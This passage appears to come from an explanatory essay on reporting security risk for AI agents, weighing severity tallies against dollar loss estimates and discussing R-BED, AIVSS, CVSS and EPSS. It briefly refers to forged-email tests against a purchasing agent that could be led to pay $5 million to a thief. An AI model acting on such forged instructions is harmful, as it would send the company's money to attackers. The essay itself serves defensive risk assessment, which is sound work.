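The last two rows resemble a proposal in *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) for recording evidence about AI systems. Each piece of evidence applies to a particular configuration and has an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. When something changes, the owner discards only the evidence that depended on it. If the purchasing agent got a new model, for example, the forged-email results would no longer count, but a test showing that the bank enforces a payment limit would still be valid.

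Srivastava also wants a severe or irreversible consequence to keep its classification even when safeguards exist, whereas under AIVSS, strong safeguards can reduce any finding to Medium. R-BED allows a figure for tail loss only if it is based on a defensible distribution. Under that rule, the auditor could describe the $5 million theft but should not calculate an expected shortfall from one guessed probability.

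A company with several agents could put the main scenarios for all of them in one risk register. NIST recommends using a register to document the likelihood and impact of threats, which helps an organisation set priorities across all its systems.

### What the numbers cost

The most obvious drawback is the time required. In the ransomware study, each expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and reasons, for a single model. The researchers say this takes weeks or months, and only nine of the 43 experts they invited agreed to take part. A security team with hundreds of findings and a week to sort them can't do anything similar.

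CERT/CC argues, more basically, that numbers are useful when data exist and people agree on how to measure, and that neither is true of software flaws yet. This is a strong argument against estimating a probability for each of ten findings, but a weaker one against estimating the size of a loss, because a company knows how much its agent can pay, to whom, and how often somebody checks. An auditor can reasonably quantify the loss and leave the probability vague.

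A director who reads "2%" may assume that somebody measured it. A range shows that the figure is uncertain, and using it can also change the estimate. If 0.2%, 2% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure, the average is 4.1% and the expected loss is about $203,000 a year, about twice the $100,000 that a report would give if it used only the middle guess.

Guesses are easy to manipulate, too. A manager who wants to keep the payment tool could argue for 0.2%, which would reduce the theft's expected loss to $10,000 a year, far below the crash's. Severity ratings have the same weakness, as disputes over CVSS scores show, but a percentage may be harder for an outsider to challenge than a choice between Medium and High.

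The director often doesn't need to settle the exact figure. Suppose phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details costs $5,000 a year and would always prevent the theft. It is worth doing if the yearly chance of a $5 million loss is above 0.1%. Every value in the auditor's range is higher than that, so the company can act without knowing whether the chance is closer to 0.2% or 10%. The estimate would need more work only if the safeguard cost much more. At $200,000 a year, for example, the chance would have to be above 4%, which falls within the auditor's range.

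### Whether any method improves decisions

There is little evidence that any of these methods leads to better decisions. The best evidence concerns EPSS, which selected more of the flaws that attackers later used in 2025. But Martinuz and Ceravolo measured which flaws each system selected, not whether companies that used EPSS suffered fewer attacks or lost less money. More than 99% of the flaws that EPSS selected did not enter CISA's catalogue during the test period.

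There is even less evidence for the other methods. Srivastava doesn't claim that R-BED improves decisions, and lists seven hypotheses for others to test. Jackson and colleagues explain that models of AI risk are hard to check against past attacks because reports of the same kind of attack often disagree about the damage, and many don't record whether the attacker used AI. They still think building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because people have to state their assumptions and can see where evidence is missing.

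How people understand a report is easier to study. In Sutherland and colleagues' experiment, readers compared risks much better when a fivefold increase in risk came with a fivefold increase in the label's value. This suggests that dollar amounts would help a director more than "medium" and "high". But the participants were answering questions about imaginary floods, and nobody knows whether the same change would lead a company to spend its security budget better.

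The lack of evidence applies to severity tallies as well, so it isn't a reason to prefer them. The argument for the rewritten report is that a director can't weigh a $5 million theft that the summary doesn't mention, and adding it takes a few lines.

### Where a plain tally is the better tool

A tally is still better for sorting a long list quickly. One scan of six agent projects raised 617 findings. Spending ten minutes on each would take more than 100 hours, and most would probably turn out to be minor. Severity levels help a team decide where to start, and the count shows roughly how much work there is.

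Simple levels can also be fairly consistent if raters follow clear instructions. Aviv and colleagues asked eight people to rate threats to an agent payment protocol using AIVSS's questions. The researchers then calculated severity bands from the answers, and 111 of 120 (92.5%) matched the band calculated from the original rater's answers. Agreement was much higher than in Wunder's study of CVSS, although Aviv's raters had first practised on two examples, and high agreement is easier to reach if most threats fall in the same band. Nobody has shown that people can estimate the yearly chance of a theft as consistently.

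For many agents, a tally is all the owner needs. If an agent can only draft replies for an employee to check and send, and can't reach confidential data, its worst credible outcome is probably an embarrassing email. A tally is also enough for the purchasing agent in a test environment with no real money. A few lines about the worst outcome are worth adding when the agent can cause a loss that the company could not easily absorb.
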